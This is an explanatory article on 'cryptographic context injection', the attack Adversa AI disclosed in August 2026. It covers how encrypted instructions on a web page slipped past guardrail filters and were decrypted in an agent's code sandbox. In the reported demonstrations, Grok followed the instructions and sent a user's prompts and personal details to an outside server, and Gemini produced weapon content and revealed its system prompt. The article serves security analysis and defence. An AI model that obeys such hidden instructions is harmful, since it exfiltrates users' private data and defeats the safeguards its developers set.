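# Cryptographic context injection, the attack on AI guardrails disclosed by Adversa in August 2026

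## What are AI agents, guardrails and prompt injection?

Cryptographic context injection is an attack on AI systems in which malicious instructions pass the safety filters in encrypted form and the system then decrypts them itself. The security firm Adversa AI disclosed it on 20 August 2026 in a post titled *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026). *Zero-Click Grok Chat History Theft* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Adversa researcher Rony Utevsky devised the technique. In Adversa's demonstrations, xAI's Grok leaked a user's chat data, and Google's Gemini produced content it normally refuses.

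Grok and Gemini are chat assistants that can also run programs. In the demonstration, Grok also opened a web page.

### How an agent handles a request

Each assistant is built on a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces more text. In *How coding agents work*, the software developer Simon Willison explains that the text first becomes a series of tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. The model then adds more tokens to the series.

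A language model retains nothing from one run to the next. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a tutorial that builds an agent in fewer than 350 lines of code, shows this with a bare chatbot. The author typed that their shirt was blue, then asked what colour it was, and the model replied that it had no way of knowing. The tutorial fixes this by sending the whole conversation back with every new message. A model's context is all the text it has available when it produces its next output. In an agent, that includes fetched pages and tool results as well as the conversation.

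An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a code runner, that it can use by itself. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) writes that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs this loop and gives the model tools, permissions and data. It lists the available tools in the context. When a tool would help, the model produces a line of text in an agreed format that names the tool and its input, such as a weather lookup and "San Francisco". The harness detects that line, runs the tool, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary answer.

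The model therefore never runs a tool directly, and it can't inspect how a tool works. The tutorial's agent has a tool for reading the temperature of a room, but the tool is a function that always returns 25 without measuring anything. The model still reported a temperature of 25 °C.

Suppose a user gives a chat agent the address of a long article about heating bills and types "summarize this page". The harness builds a context from the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer, which the user normally doesn't see), the list of tools, any earlier conversation, and the new request. The model's first output is a call to the browsing tool. The harness fetches the article and adds its text to the context, and the model runs again on this longer input. If the article contains a table of prices, the model may write a short program to average them. The harness runs the program and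 adds its output to the context. The model then writes the summary.

The program runs in a code sandbox, an isolated environment for programs that the agent has written. According to OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), this isolation is meant to prevent harmful changes when a model runs code. The sandbox limits what the program can reach while it runs, but whatever the program prints still goes back into the context, like the result of any other tool.

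The user sees one question and one answer, but by the end the context contains text from the developer, the user, the article's author, anyone who commented on the article, and a program.

### Where the guardrails act

A guardrail is a safeguard meant to stop harmful input or output, whether or not the harm is intentional (Arntz, 2026, *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*). Most of the guardrails relevant here are filters, programs that classify text as acceptable or unacceptable. Many filters are themselves AI models.

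An input filter checks text before it reaches the main model. In the example, it would check the words "summarize this page", which are harmless. The article is riskier, but the filter checks it only if the developer has also placed the filter between the browsing tool and the context. An output filter checks the finished text before it reaches the user. According to SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026), such filters are limited because they classify text without executing it.

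The model's own training comes between the two. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and to give less weight to commands found in outside material. OpenAI calls its research on the second problem the Instruction Hierarchy. Training affects every run of the model, so in the example it influences the decision to fetch the article, as well as the program and the summary. But training makes the intended behavior more likely without guaranteeing it, and OpenAI describes robustness against deliberate attack as "a hard, open problem". The company also runs automated monitors, partly because it can update them quickly when a new attack appears.

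The harness can also apply fixed rules that don't depend on judging what a text means. For instance, OpenAI's products have the user confirm purchases and approve certain links before the agent opens them.

### Instructions and data in one stream

This effort to tell good text from bad is needed because the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data. It receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the article about heating bills as one series of tokens.

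Developers label the parts of a model's input with special markers, called role tags, which show where the user's words begin and end and which text came from a tool. The model is also supposed to use the tags to decide whose instructions to follow. It should put the system prompt ahead of the user, and it may use text from a tool to inform its answer but should never follow instructions in that text. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of these tags. They built probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which role the model has assigned to each token. To make sure the probes learned only about tags, the team trained them on identical passages wrapped in different tags.

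They then tried the probes on a conversation about gardening. The probe for the model's own reasoning gave the reasoning passages an average score of 85% with the correct tags in place and 83% with every tag removed. Apparently the style of the passages was enough to mark them as reasoning, and when style and tag indicated different sources, the probes followed the style. This was a single conversation on one fairly small open model, but the team found the same pattern in others. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least confusion about the source of text and 70% where they measured the most.

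Older technologies have had versions of this problem. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that the telephone network once carried its control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so anyone who whistled the right tones could operate the switches. Phone companies ended this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel. A closer parallel is SQL injection, named after the standard language for querying databases. An attacker types part of a database command into a text field, such as a search box, and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the text can't act as a command.

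A taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many weaknesses of LLM applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, and calls the flaw similar to the one behind SQL injection. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the comparison is dangerous because it leads experienced engineers to expect an equally clean fix. A database treats commands and data differently, so a fix can enforce the difference, but a language model only predicts the next token. The two sources don't disagree about the fault itself, and David C's warning about remedies seems right, because nobody has yet found an equivalent of SQL's parameterised queries for language models.

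Without one, the model has to weigh conflicting instructions using habits learned in training. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, calls the result a confused deputy, an old computer security term for a program with broad permissions that someone with fewer permissions misuses. Guardrails are controls outside the model that reduce this risk. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) compares them to a rail on a dangerous bend, put up by an engineer who should have banked the road.

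### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, means getting a model to follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the application, usually to divert it from its task or to make it reveal its system prompt. A mild example is getting a shop's customer-service bot to do homework.

An injection is indirect when the instructions arrive in content that the model was asked to read. In David C's example, a recruiter uses an LLM to score applications. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. Similarly, anyone who can comment under the article about heating bills can get text into the context of every agent that summarizes the page with its comments. The user has done nothing unusual and may never see the comment.

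The harm a prompt injection can do depends largely on the agent's tools and the data it can reach. In a mild example from OpenAI, a rigged apartment listing gets an agent to recommend it over better ones. In a more serious one, an email gets an agent to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. Sending private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a similar example in which a supposed vendor inquiry carries instructions in white text. The user has asked for help replying to meeting requests, but the agent first forwards confidential emails to an outside address. Forwarding email is an ordinary function of such an agent, and an output filter that checks only the final reply to the user would not detect it.

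A jailbreak gets a model to produce content that its developer has trained or configured it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The attacker is normally the user, and any victims are the people harmed by the use of that content and, to a lesser degree, the developer. An indirect injection usually harms the user instead.

People confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking often enough that Willison (2024) wrote a post arguing that they are different. Published definitions also vary. NIST classifies jailbreaks as direct attacks on a model but notes that an injection can carry a jailbreak, while Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection only if it imitates a source with more authority than the user. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* distinguishes injection, which aims to hijack a task, from jailbreaking, which aims to draw out forbidden content, and adds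 that attackers often combine them. The most useful question when judging an incident is who gets hurt. By that test, Adversa's two demonstrations are different kinds of attack, even though they share a technique. The Grok demonstration was an indirect injection against the user, and the Gemini demonstration was a jailbreak that the user typed in.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation, put prompt injection at the top of its list of risks for LLM applications in August 2026, for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Recorded incidents are still fairly few, so the ranking reflects what practitioners expect more than the damage so far.

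### Encryption and encoding

Encryption uses a key to turn readable text, the plaintext, into a scrambled form, the ciphertext. The key is a long number that must be kept secret, but the procedure can be public. Adversa used AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, a published standard that protects a great deal of ordinary web traffic. The shortest AES key has 128 binary digits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different keys, far too many for any computer to try. Anyone with the right key can recover the plaintext almost instantly.

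An encoding can look just as unreadable, but it has no key. Base64, a common encoding, turns "hello" into "aGVsbG8=". It splits the data into groups of six binary digits and writes each group as one of 64 characters from a public table, which anyone can use in reverse. Engineers designed it to send images and other files through email systems that could handle only plain text, not to keep them secret. Simple ciphers, such as moving every letter three places along the alphabet, are hardly safer, since there are only 25 such shifts to try.

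A language model can often decode base64 or a simple letter cipher unaided because it learned the patterns in training. AES puts every block of data through ten or more rounds of exact operations, and as Adversa AI points out, a model can't shortcut these with what it has learned, so it needs to run a program. An agent with a code sandbox can do that, but a filter that only classifies text has only the ciphertext to classify.

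## What did Adversa show, and how strong is the evidence?

Adversa demonstrated its technique on two public products, the web versions of Grok and Gemini.

### The two demonstrations

In the first demonstration, Adversa put encrypted text on an ordinary-looking web page and asked the web version of Grok to summarize the page. Grok decrypted the text, followed the instructions in it and sent a request to a server that stood in for an attacker's. The request included the user's name, rough location and subscription tier, along with every prompt the user had typed in that conversation. According to Adversa, Grok didn't ask for confirmation or show a warning.

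These details were already in Grok's context, so it didn't have to break into an account to get them. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, a 2024 investigation by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, notes that xAI had begun to add the user's name, handle and region to Grok's context. That makes Adversa's list of leaked items quite believable.

The public evidence is a video and a redacted excerpt from Grok's reasoning trace, the running notes that a model produces as it works. The conversation in the video contains a private health summary, which Adversa included as an example of what a user might lose. Adversa blacked out parts of the recording and says they contain only code traces and web addresses, with no warnings. Viewers cannot verify this, and the absence of a warning is an important part of the claim.

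Adversa calls the attack "zero-click", a term that usually describes attacks that need no action from the victim, such as a message that compromises a phone on arrival. Here the user must ask Grok to read a particular page, and Adversa means that the user doesn't have to do anything more after that. SecurityWeek describes this step as social engineering, in which the attacker persuades the target to have Grok analyze the page. Both descriptions are fair, but "zero-click" on its own makes the attack sound more automatic than it is.

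The second demonstration took place on Google's public Gemini chat site, with the user as the attacker. Gemini produced several paragraphs on building an incendiary weapon, which it normally refuses to help with. Adversa doesn't say whether anyone checked that the instructions would work, so the result is evidence that a safeguard failed, but not necessarily that the instructions would help a criminal.

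With a modified version of the attack, Adversa also got Gemini to reveal its system prompt, including the line forbidding its disclosure. A model asked for its system prompt may invent one, but Adversa gives two good reasons to think this one is genuine. Repeated extractions produced the same text, and the text matched a prompt for Gemini 3 Flash that other researchers had independently extracted and published. The leak is less serious because the text was already public. Adversa identified the model as Gemini 3 Flash from the extracted text, so that identification depends on the text being genuine.

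No user data left Gemini. Utevsky told The Register (*Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*) that the Grok scenario doesn't work on Gemini because it doesn't let the programs it runs reach outside websites.

The Gemini result is interesting mainly because the technique that worked on Grok also worked on another company's product, which has a different model and different filters. One more jailbreak would be unremarkable on its own. Huxiu's *马斯克的Grok4.5刚追上Claude，转头就把用户整个代码库偷偷打包带走* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator published a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 within hours of the model's release.

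### How often the attack worked

Adversa gives no counts in its post, writing only that success rates "vary by target and shift over time". Other accounts report that the company succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts on Grok. The AI Downside's *Grok Can Be Tricked Into Handing Your Chat History to a Web* (2026), an article from a site that documents AI failures, gives only approximate figures, roughly 40% of about 20 attempts. Earlier work by Utevsky reported that the technique succeeded in 5 of 5 attempts on Gemini.

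| Test | Reported result | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, encrypted instructions | 8 of 20 succeeded | 22% to 61% |
| Grok, same instructions in plaintext | Refused | – |
| Gemini, earlier work | 5 of 5 succeeded | 57% to 100% |
| Gemini, by August 2026 | Sharp fall, no count | – |
| GPT-5 | Could not follow the decryption instructions | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flagged an injection | – |

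The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals, a standard way to express how uncertain a success rate is when the sample is small. If someone repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a success rate *p* observed in *n* attempts, with *z* = 1.96, the limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

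For 8 of 20, *p* is 0.4. The formula gives a midpoint of 41.6% and a margin of 19.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 22% to 61%. For Gemini's 5 of 5, the interval is 57% to 100%. The simpler formula in introductory textbooks would give the Gemini result no margin of error, because *p*(1 − *p*) is zero when every attempt succeeds, but five attempts are too few to justify that much confidence.

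Even one success would have shown that Grok was vulnerable, since it should never send a user's prompts to a stranger. But eight successes in 20 attempts give only a rough idea of how often the attack works. If the true rate were 25%, eight or more successes would still occur about one time in ten. If it were 60%, eight or fewer would occur about one time in 18. On Gemini, five successes in a row make it unlikely that the first was a rare fluke, but an attack that worked only half the time would still produce such a run about 3% of the time.

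These calculations also assume that every attempt had the same chance of success. That is doubtful for Grok, because the attempts began in June and Adversa was still reproducing the attack on 19 August. In that time xAI could have changed the model or its filters, and Adversa could have improved its instructions. If so, 40% is an average over different conditions, and the success rate on a given day may have been well above or below it.

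Most of the 12 failures reportedly happened because Grok made mistakes in the decryption. That accounts for at least 7 failures, so Grok recovered readable instructions in at most 13 of the 20 attempts. It followed them in 8, which is at least 8 out of 13, or about 62%. The 40% figure therefore combines how often Grok decrypted the text with how often it followed the instructions it found, and only the second is relevant to safety. A failed decryption protects the user only by accident, and a model that made fewer programming mistakes would offer less of this protection.

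Adversa reports that the attack's success rate against Gemini had fallen sharply since June but that the weakness "isn't fully closed". The AI Downside describes this as "largely mitigated", which is more reassuring than Adversa's wording. Adversa gives no August count, so outsiders can't tell whether the attack then worked one time in three or one time in fifty. The earlier 5 of 5 result doesn't show how Gemini behaved by the time Adversa published.

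### Did the encryption make the difference?

Grok refused the same instructions in plaintext, which supports Adversa's explanation more than any of the success rates do. Without that comparison, the leak could be explained as an ordinary indirect injection that would have worked just as well unencrypted.

The strength of the comparison depends on how many times Adversa tried the plaintext version. If encryption made no difference and plaintext instructions also succeeded 40% of the time, a single plaintext attempt would still fail 60% of the time, so one refusal would be very weak evidence that encryption helps. It would take six refusals in a row for the probability of such a run to fall below 5% (0.6⁶ is about 4.7%). Twenty refusals in 20 attempts would be strong evidence, because the upper limit of the Wilson interval for the plaintext success rate would be about 16%, below the lower limit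 for the encrypted version.

Adversa claims in its post that the same text, pasted directly into a prompt, would never gain the credibility it gets from passing through the sandbox. That is a strong claim, and the post doesn't describe an experiment comparing the two methods. It is still plausible, because developers have put a lot of work into getting models to resist plain injected commands, and a current product would probably refuse them.

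Even a solid plaintext comparison would not fully establish the cause. Grok might refuse the plaintext because a filter recognizes it, or because the model has learned not to follow commands on web pages. Encryption could help an attacker get past either safeguard, by hiding the text from the filter or by making the model treat the decrypted text as the result of its own work. Adversa believes both happen. An outside tester would see much the same refusal in either case, but xAI could check its records to see which safeguard had acted.

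### Results on other models

Reports of tests on two other companies' models describe different failures. OpenAI's GPT-5 could not follow the decryption instructions, so the malicious instructions never became readable and the test did not show whether GPT-5 would have obeyed them. Like Grok's botched decryptions, this result should not be counted as successful resistance.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged an injection, which looks like a working defence. But the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance, issued two notes on the attack, and they differ on whether Claude flagged it before or after decrypting anything. If it did so before, it was reacting to the request itself, and encryption doesn't help an attacker get around that. Flagging it afterwards would mean Claude had read the hidden instructions and identified them as hostile even though they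 came from its own sandbox. That would count against Adversa's view that models trust such output, at least as a general rule.

Both results are weak evidence about the products people were using when Adversa published. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025, and by July 2026 Huxiu was comparing Grok 4.5 with GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Adversa's post doesn't mention either test.

### Where the reports disagree

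Adversa's post lists the full set of the user's prompts in the conversation among the stolen data, but its title refers to stolen "chat histories", which a reader could easily take to mean everything in the user's account. The Hacker News' *New Cryptographic Context Injection Attack Could Let Web Pages Steal Grok Chat* (2026) likewise refers to prompts from the ongoing conversation. The AI Downside at one point refers to the contents of the current conversation, which could be taken to include Grok's replies, but Adversa doesn't list those.

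Smith gives the narrowest reading in *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History*, an article for the security vendor Gridinsoft. Smith warns readers not to assume that unrelated chats or the whole account archive leaked, and stresses that Adversa ran a controlled demonstration. This reading fits the evidence best, though even a single conversation can include medical details or a pasted contract.

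OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, lists passwords among the stolen data, which Adversa never reported. The entry's summary is labeled "AI generated", and the error probably comes from a different case. Ars Technica opened its article on Grok by recalling an attack earlier that week in which Microsoft 365 Copilot leaked a password from a user's inbox. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), a short item based on the Ars Technica article, also mentions both cases. A program summarizing such coverage could easily merge them. A password that a user had typed into the conversation would leak with the other prompts, but Adversa's demonstration did not include one.

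Sources also conflict over who tested what. According to one of the Cloud Security Alliance notes, The Register reproduced the Gemini result, but The Register's article describes Adversa's experiment and quotes Utevsky without reporting a test of its own.

Ars Technica reported on 20 August that Grok was still leaking data, but did not say who had checked. The most likely basis for the claim is Adversa's own test, which had reproduced the attack the day before. SC Media then repeated the claim, citing Ars Technica. Only Adversa is known to have run the attack, so the two articles are not evidence of independent confirmation.

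The reports also leave unclear which version of Grok Adversa tested. They date the attempts from June and name the model as "Grok 4.5 Fast", but Grok 4.5 launched on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Even the private beta at SpaceX and Tesla began only in late June, after Adversa had reported a working attack to xAI on 3 June. The first successes must therefore have been on an older model, perhaps Grok 4.3, which Huxiu names as the predecessor.

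The name is also odd. SpaceXAI, as xAI has been called since its merger with SpaceX, announced at launch that Grok 4.5 was available in its coding tool Grok Build, in the code editor Cursor and through its developer console. It did not list the Grok web chat, which Adversa targeted, though Huxiu reported on 15 July that Grok 4.5 was open to all users. *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter's summary of the release, mentions a fast variant only in Cursor. "Fast" may have been only a speed setting in the chat application.

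Most likely, Adversa's attempts continued across a change of model, and the newest name was later applied to all of them. This wouldn't cast doubt on the leak. If anything, an attack that worked before and after a new release would be more worrying than one that depended on a quirk of a single version. But it would make the 40% figure less reliable, because that figure may combine results from two models with quite different rates. A breakdown of the 20 attempts by date and version would show whether this happened.

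### What Adversa claims is new

Adversa says its attack is new because strong encryption forces the agent to run a program to recover the attacker's instructions, which then arrive as the output of the agent's own code. In earlier cipher-based attacks, according to Adversa, the model decoded the text itself.

The earlier attacks Adversa has in mind include CipherChat and CodeChameleon. CipherChat showed that models could converse in cipher and give answers that their safety training should have prevented. CodeChameleon gave the model an encoded request and a function for decoding it. According to Adversa, the model did the decoding in both attacks without running any code.

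Adversa acknowledges that other parts of the attack are older. It credits Rehberger with showing since 2023 that a code interpreter's outbound requests can leak private data. Hiding a prompt from a filter that is weaker than the model behind it isn't new either. In December 2025, Quanta Magazine described research in which a team hid a malicious prompt inside a puzzle, exploiting the need for filters to be smaller and faster than the models they protect.

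So the new element is fairly narrow, a particular route by which instructions reach the model. Adversa makes a reasonable case that the route matters, since text from the agent's own sandbox may get less scrutiny than text from a stranger's web page. But its post reports no test of the same instructions on Grok or Gemini under a weak cipher. The demonstrations therefore show that the attack sometimes worked with strong encryption, but not that it worked because the encryption was strong.

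### Adversa's interest and the lack of replication

Adversa sells security for AI agents. In its post, it invites readers to book a demonstration and follows its advice to defenders with a description of its own platform for protecting coding agents. Adversa writes that only a few tools combine the controls it recommends and that its platform is one that can stop this attack. It also reports reproducing the Grok attack against an unnamed coding agent and says that the platform intervened as soon as the decrypted text appeared. Adversa doesn't give counts for this test or say how often the platform raises false alarms.

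A company in this position gains if readers believe that the threat is serious, new and too much for model developers to handle alone. This incentive probably influenced the presentation more than the findings. Words such as "zero-click" and "chat histories" make the headline more alarming than the details justify, and the post leaves out the 12 failures on Grok, the flag from Claude and GPT-5's inability to follow the instructions. But Adversa also volunteers that the attack had become much less effective against Gemini and that encryption doesn't guarantee that a model will comply, and it names earlier researchers whose work overlaps with its own.

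Adversa seems very unlikely to have fabricated its report. The claim concerns a public product, and xAI could check it against its own records, so a false report would be a serious risk for Adversa, whose business depends on its reputation among security professionals. However, xAI's acknowledgement of the report did not confirm that the attack worked, and SpaceX did not respond to The Register's request for comment.

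No independent team appears to have published a replication by early December 2026. Adversa withheld its working payloads so that criminals couldn't copy them, which was sensible but also prevents outsiders from rerunning the same test. If outsiders built their own version and it failed, they wouldn't know whether Adversa had overstated the result, xAI had fixed the flaw, or their version was worse. Adversa could solve much of this problem by sharing the material privately with a university group or a government testing body, and by publishing a log of its attempts with the payloads removed.

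Rehberger's 2024 investigation of Grok had firmer support, because three other users reproduced its finding that Grok could leak similar data. That result makes Adversa's account of the leak easier to believe, but it can't confirm the role of encryption, which Rehberger's attack didn't use.

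## Why did the filters miss it, and is the weakness fundamental?

Two safeguards failed in the Grok demonstration. The input filter passed text it couldn't decipher, and the model then followed the instructions its own sandbox printed. Either safeguard alone could have stopped the leak. The first failure follows from how filters work, but the usual explanation of the second is Adversa's interpretation.

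### The filter checked the text too early

An input filter classifies the text of a web page, *x*. If the filter approves *x*, the agent may run a program *g* on it. The result, *g*(*x*), goes into the context and influences what the agent does next. Approving *x* gives no assurance about *g*(*x*) unless the filter also computes *g*.

The difference between *x* and *g*(*x*) is often small. If the program only copies a paragraph, then *g*(*x*) = *x* and the filter's approval still holds. If the page contains base64, a filter built on a language model can sometimes decode it unaided, which amounts to computing *g*. The filter can't do this with AES, because decryption requires running a program.

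Two web pages could differ only in their ciphertext, with one hiding a soup recipe and the other an attacker's instructions. Without decryption, both ciphertexts look like random characters, so the filter can't tell the pages apart. If it blocks 2% of the pages with recipes, it will also block about 2% of the pages with attacks. To stop every attack, it would have to block all ciphertext, including the examples in cryptography lessons and software manuals.

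Adversa's web page contained one readable clue, the key and a request to decrypt the text. Few ordinary articles ask readers to decrypt something, so a filter could flag that combination. Adversa recommends treating it as a reason for review but never for automatic blocking, presumably because it expects false alarms.

The cipher's strength matters little here because the attacker supplied the key. A 256-bit AES key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷, but nobody had to search them. The filter lacked only a way to run the decryption, which takes an ordinary laptop a fraction of a second. Criminals have long used the same idea in email, sending a locked attachment with its password in the message. Progress in breaking AES is irrelevant for the same reason. Live Science's *AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption* reports that AI helped find a flaw in a simplified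 version of the cipher, but even a complete break would only have revealed a key that the attacker had already supplied.

Developers have reasons not to let filters run programs. Much of a filter's appeal is its low cost, as Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* explains, and running programs would raise that cost. A filter that ran instructions from web pages would also be executing untrusted code, so it would need its own sandbox and safeguards. Guardrails therefore still inspect one piece of text at a time while agents act by running whole programs, a mismatch Utevsky described to The Register.

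Ordinary software can have a similar flaw, known as "time of check to time of use". In a textbook case, a program with high privileges checks that a user may write to a certain file and opens the file a moment later. In between, the user replaces the file with a symbolic link, a kind of shortcut, to a protected system file, so the program writes to a file it never checked. Utevsky told The Register that SymJack, an earlier Adversa attack, achieved the same result through symbolic links and the behavior of the command shell, so the mismatch doesn't depend on encryption.

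The parallel isn't exact. In the file example, the attacker has to change something between the check and the use, and programmers can prevent that by keeping hold of the file they checked. In Adversa's attack, the web page never changes, but the agent itself turns part of it into something new.

A closer precedent is a flaw that Microsoft fixed in its IIS web server in 2001. The server decoded a requested address, checked it for forbidden locations and then mistakenly decoded it again, so an address could pass the check and then turn into a forbidden one. The standard remedy is to finish decoding before checking. This works for a web server because its developers know in advance which decoding applies. An agent that can run any program has no fixed list of transformations for the filter to undo beforehand, so some check has to come after the program has run.

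SecurityWeek points out that encryption can defeat filters on output as well as input. In the Grok demonstration, a filter on the final reply would have made no difference, because the data left in a web request.

### How a stranger's text became trusted output

After the filter missed the encrypted instructions, the attack still depended on Grok following them once they were decrypted. According to Adversa, a model treats output from its sandbox much as a program treats its own internal state, and scrutinizes it less than it would a web page. The company calls this "trust laundering".

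In security terms, the text lost its provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from. Engineers who track provenance use a simple rule, that a result is only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy thing that went into it. If *t* stands for the level of trust, *x* for the web page and *p* for the decryption program, the rule is:

*t*(*g*(*x*)) = min(*t*(*x*), *t*(*p*))

Under this rule, a program's output can never be more trusted than its input. Grok's decryption code may have been correct, but the text it recovered still came from an untrusted source. Adversa saw no sign that xAI's framework distinguished between the code and that text.

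The intended rules for language models already cover this case, because a sandbox's output is a tool result, like a fetched page, and the model shouldn't take instructions from either. So Grok may have applied the rule unevenly rather than lacked it. Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can outweigh the tag that marks its source, which suggests one way this could happen. Text that appears in the middle of the model's own work may look like part of that work. But they didn't test decrypted text, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

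Grok had also made a mistake before it decrypted anything. The request to decrypt was an instruction from a web page, in readable text, and Grok carried it out. The mistake is understandable, because a user who asks for a summary wants to know what the page contains, and decrypting a passage can seem like a way of reading it, as translating a French paragraph would be. Encryption is therefore only part of the explanation. The attack begins as an ordinary indirect injection with a harmless-looking request, and the encryption hides only the harmful part.

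Ars Technica offers a simpler explanation for why the model complied. Developers train LLMs to comply with requests whenever possible, and in practice the models also comply with requests in a stranger's email or web page. On this view the sandbox played no special role, and Grok might have obeyed the same words on the page if no filter had blocked them. Adversa's account predicts that Grok would obey them more often when they came from the sandbox. xAI could test this by switching off its filter and comparing how often Grok obeys the words from each source. Until someone publishes such a test, the idea that Grok trusted the sandbox's output is a reasonable hypothesis about the second failure, but it has less support than the explanation of the first.

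### How far the comparison with SQL injection holds

Adversa calls SQL injection the closest classical analogy to its attack, because in both cases a system fails to distinguish its own trusted commands from an attacker's data in the same channel. The analogy describes the fault well but is less useful for finding a remedy, as David C's warning about false hopes would suggest.

Parameterised queries work because the database settles the structure of a command before it fills in the data. The application sends a command with a blank in it, such as "find the customer whose name is ___". The database determines which table to search and what to compare, and then fills in the name. If a customer registers under a name that is itself a database command, the search looks for a customer with that name.

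This protection covers even inputs that nobody has thought of, which a filter can't guarantee. Many programmers tried to stop SQL injection with filters that searched for suspicious quotation marks and keywords, but attackers kept finding ways to write commands that the filters missed.

A language model has no stage at which the structure of its task becomes fixed. It calculates the probability of each next token from everything in the context:

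P(next token | system prompt, user's request, web page, tool results)

Any part of the context can affect the model's output. Training teaches the model to give the role tags some weight, but nothing in the calculation forces it to treat the text of a web page only as data. A developer can't simply stop the page from affecting the output, because a summary has to depend on the page. While a database only needs to compare a customer's name with other names, an assistant has to interpret the page, including any instructions an attacker has put there.

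Adversa's attack more closely resembles a less familiar variety, second-order SQL injection. Suppose a website stores a user's name safely, with a parameterised query. Later, another part of the site retrieves the name and pastes it into a command, because the programmer assumed that anything from the company's own database was safe. If the name contains part of a command, the database executes it. The user's text is treated as trusted because it passed through an internal system, as apparently happened with the decrypted instructions in Grok's sandbox. Programmers prevent this by always sending the name separately from the command, wherever the name came from. A developer can give a language model the same rule, but can't yet ensure that the model always follows it.

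### What the theory of weaker filters proves

The filter's failure looks easier to repair than the model's, since a filter could in principle have its own tool for running code. But Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) found a limit to such repairs in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*.

The paper's main theorem concerns a filter that runs much faster than the model it guards. The filter's designers may train it on real data and send prompts to the model to see how it answers, but the filter can't use the model's inner workings. It must also let nearly all harmless prompts through, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.

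The theorem also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that the sender can lock quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computation, even with many computers at once. Cryptographers have built several candidates. As is usual in cryptography, their security depends on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard.

Under these conditions, take any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts. The theorem proves that there is some model, and some source of hostile prompts that make it produce harmful output, for which the filter can't tell the hostile prompts from the harmless ones. In symbols, with ε a very small number:

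|P(filter blocks a hostile prompt) − P(filter blocks a harmless prompt)| ≤ ε

If the filter blocks 1% of harmless prompts, it will catch only about 1% of the hostile ones. This is the same problem as with the two pages with ciphertext, except that here the filter fails because it has too little computing time.

Ball and colleagues argue that a filter is only worth having if it is weaker than the model it guards. If it were equally capable, the developer could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would also need a way to ensure the filter itself was safe. This argument is less convincing in practice, because a company might well pay to run a second large model as a check on risky actions, and the main theorem doesn't rule that out.

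Other theorems in the paper cover stronger filters in less ordinary circumstances. Some apply to any filter that runs in polynomial time (roughly, any filter practical to run), but they involve a model that cooperates with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key. Another covers output filters and holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, because the harm is hard to recognize. Ball and colleagues imagine an AI-written business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a firm exclude certain clients. They also show that a filter that can edit prompts as well as block them can fail if sufficiently robust watermarks for AI-generated text exist.

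Ball and colleagues' main theorem shows that filters can't protect some models. It doesn't show that this is true of every model, though Quanta Magazine presents the work as proof that any filter-based system will always have holes. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived manner, but they reply that contrived flaws have become real before. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves used a supposedly theoretical weakness to take more than $60 million. That is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, though one example can't show how often such flaws become practical.

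An experiment inspired by the theorem gives it some practical support. A team hid a malicious prompt inside a very simple puzzle, which got past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. "We didn't really use any actual cryptography," the lead author, Jaiden Fairoze of Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine. The filters were apparently much weaker than the theorem requires.

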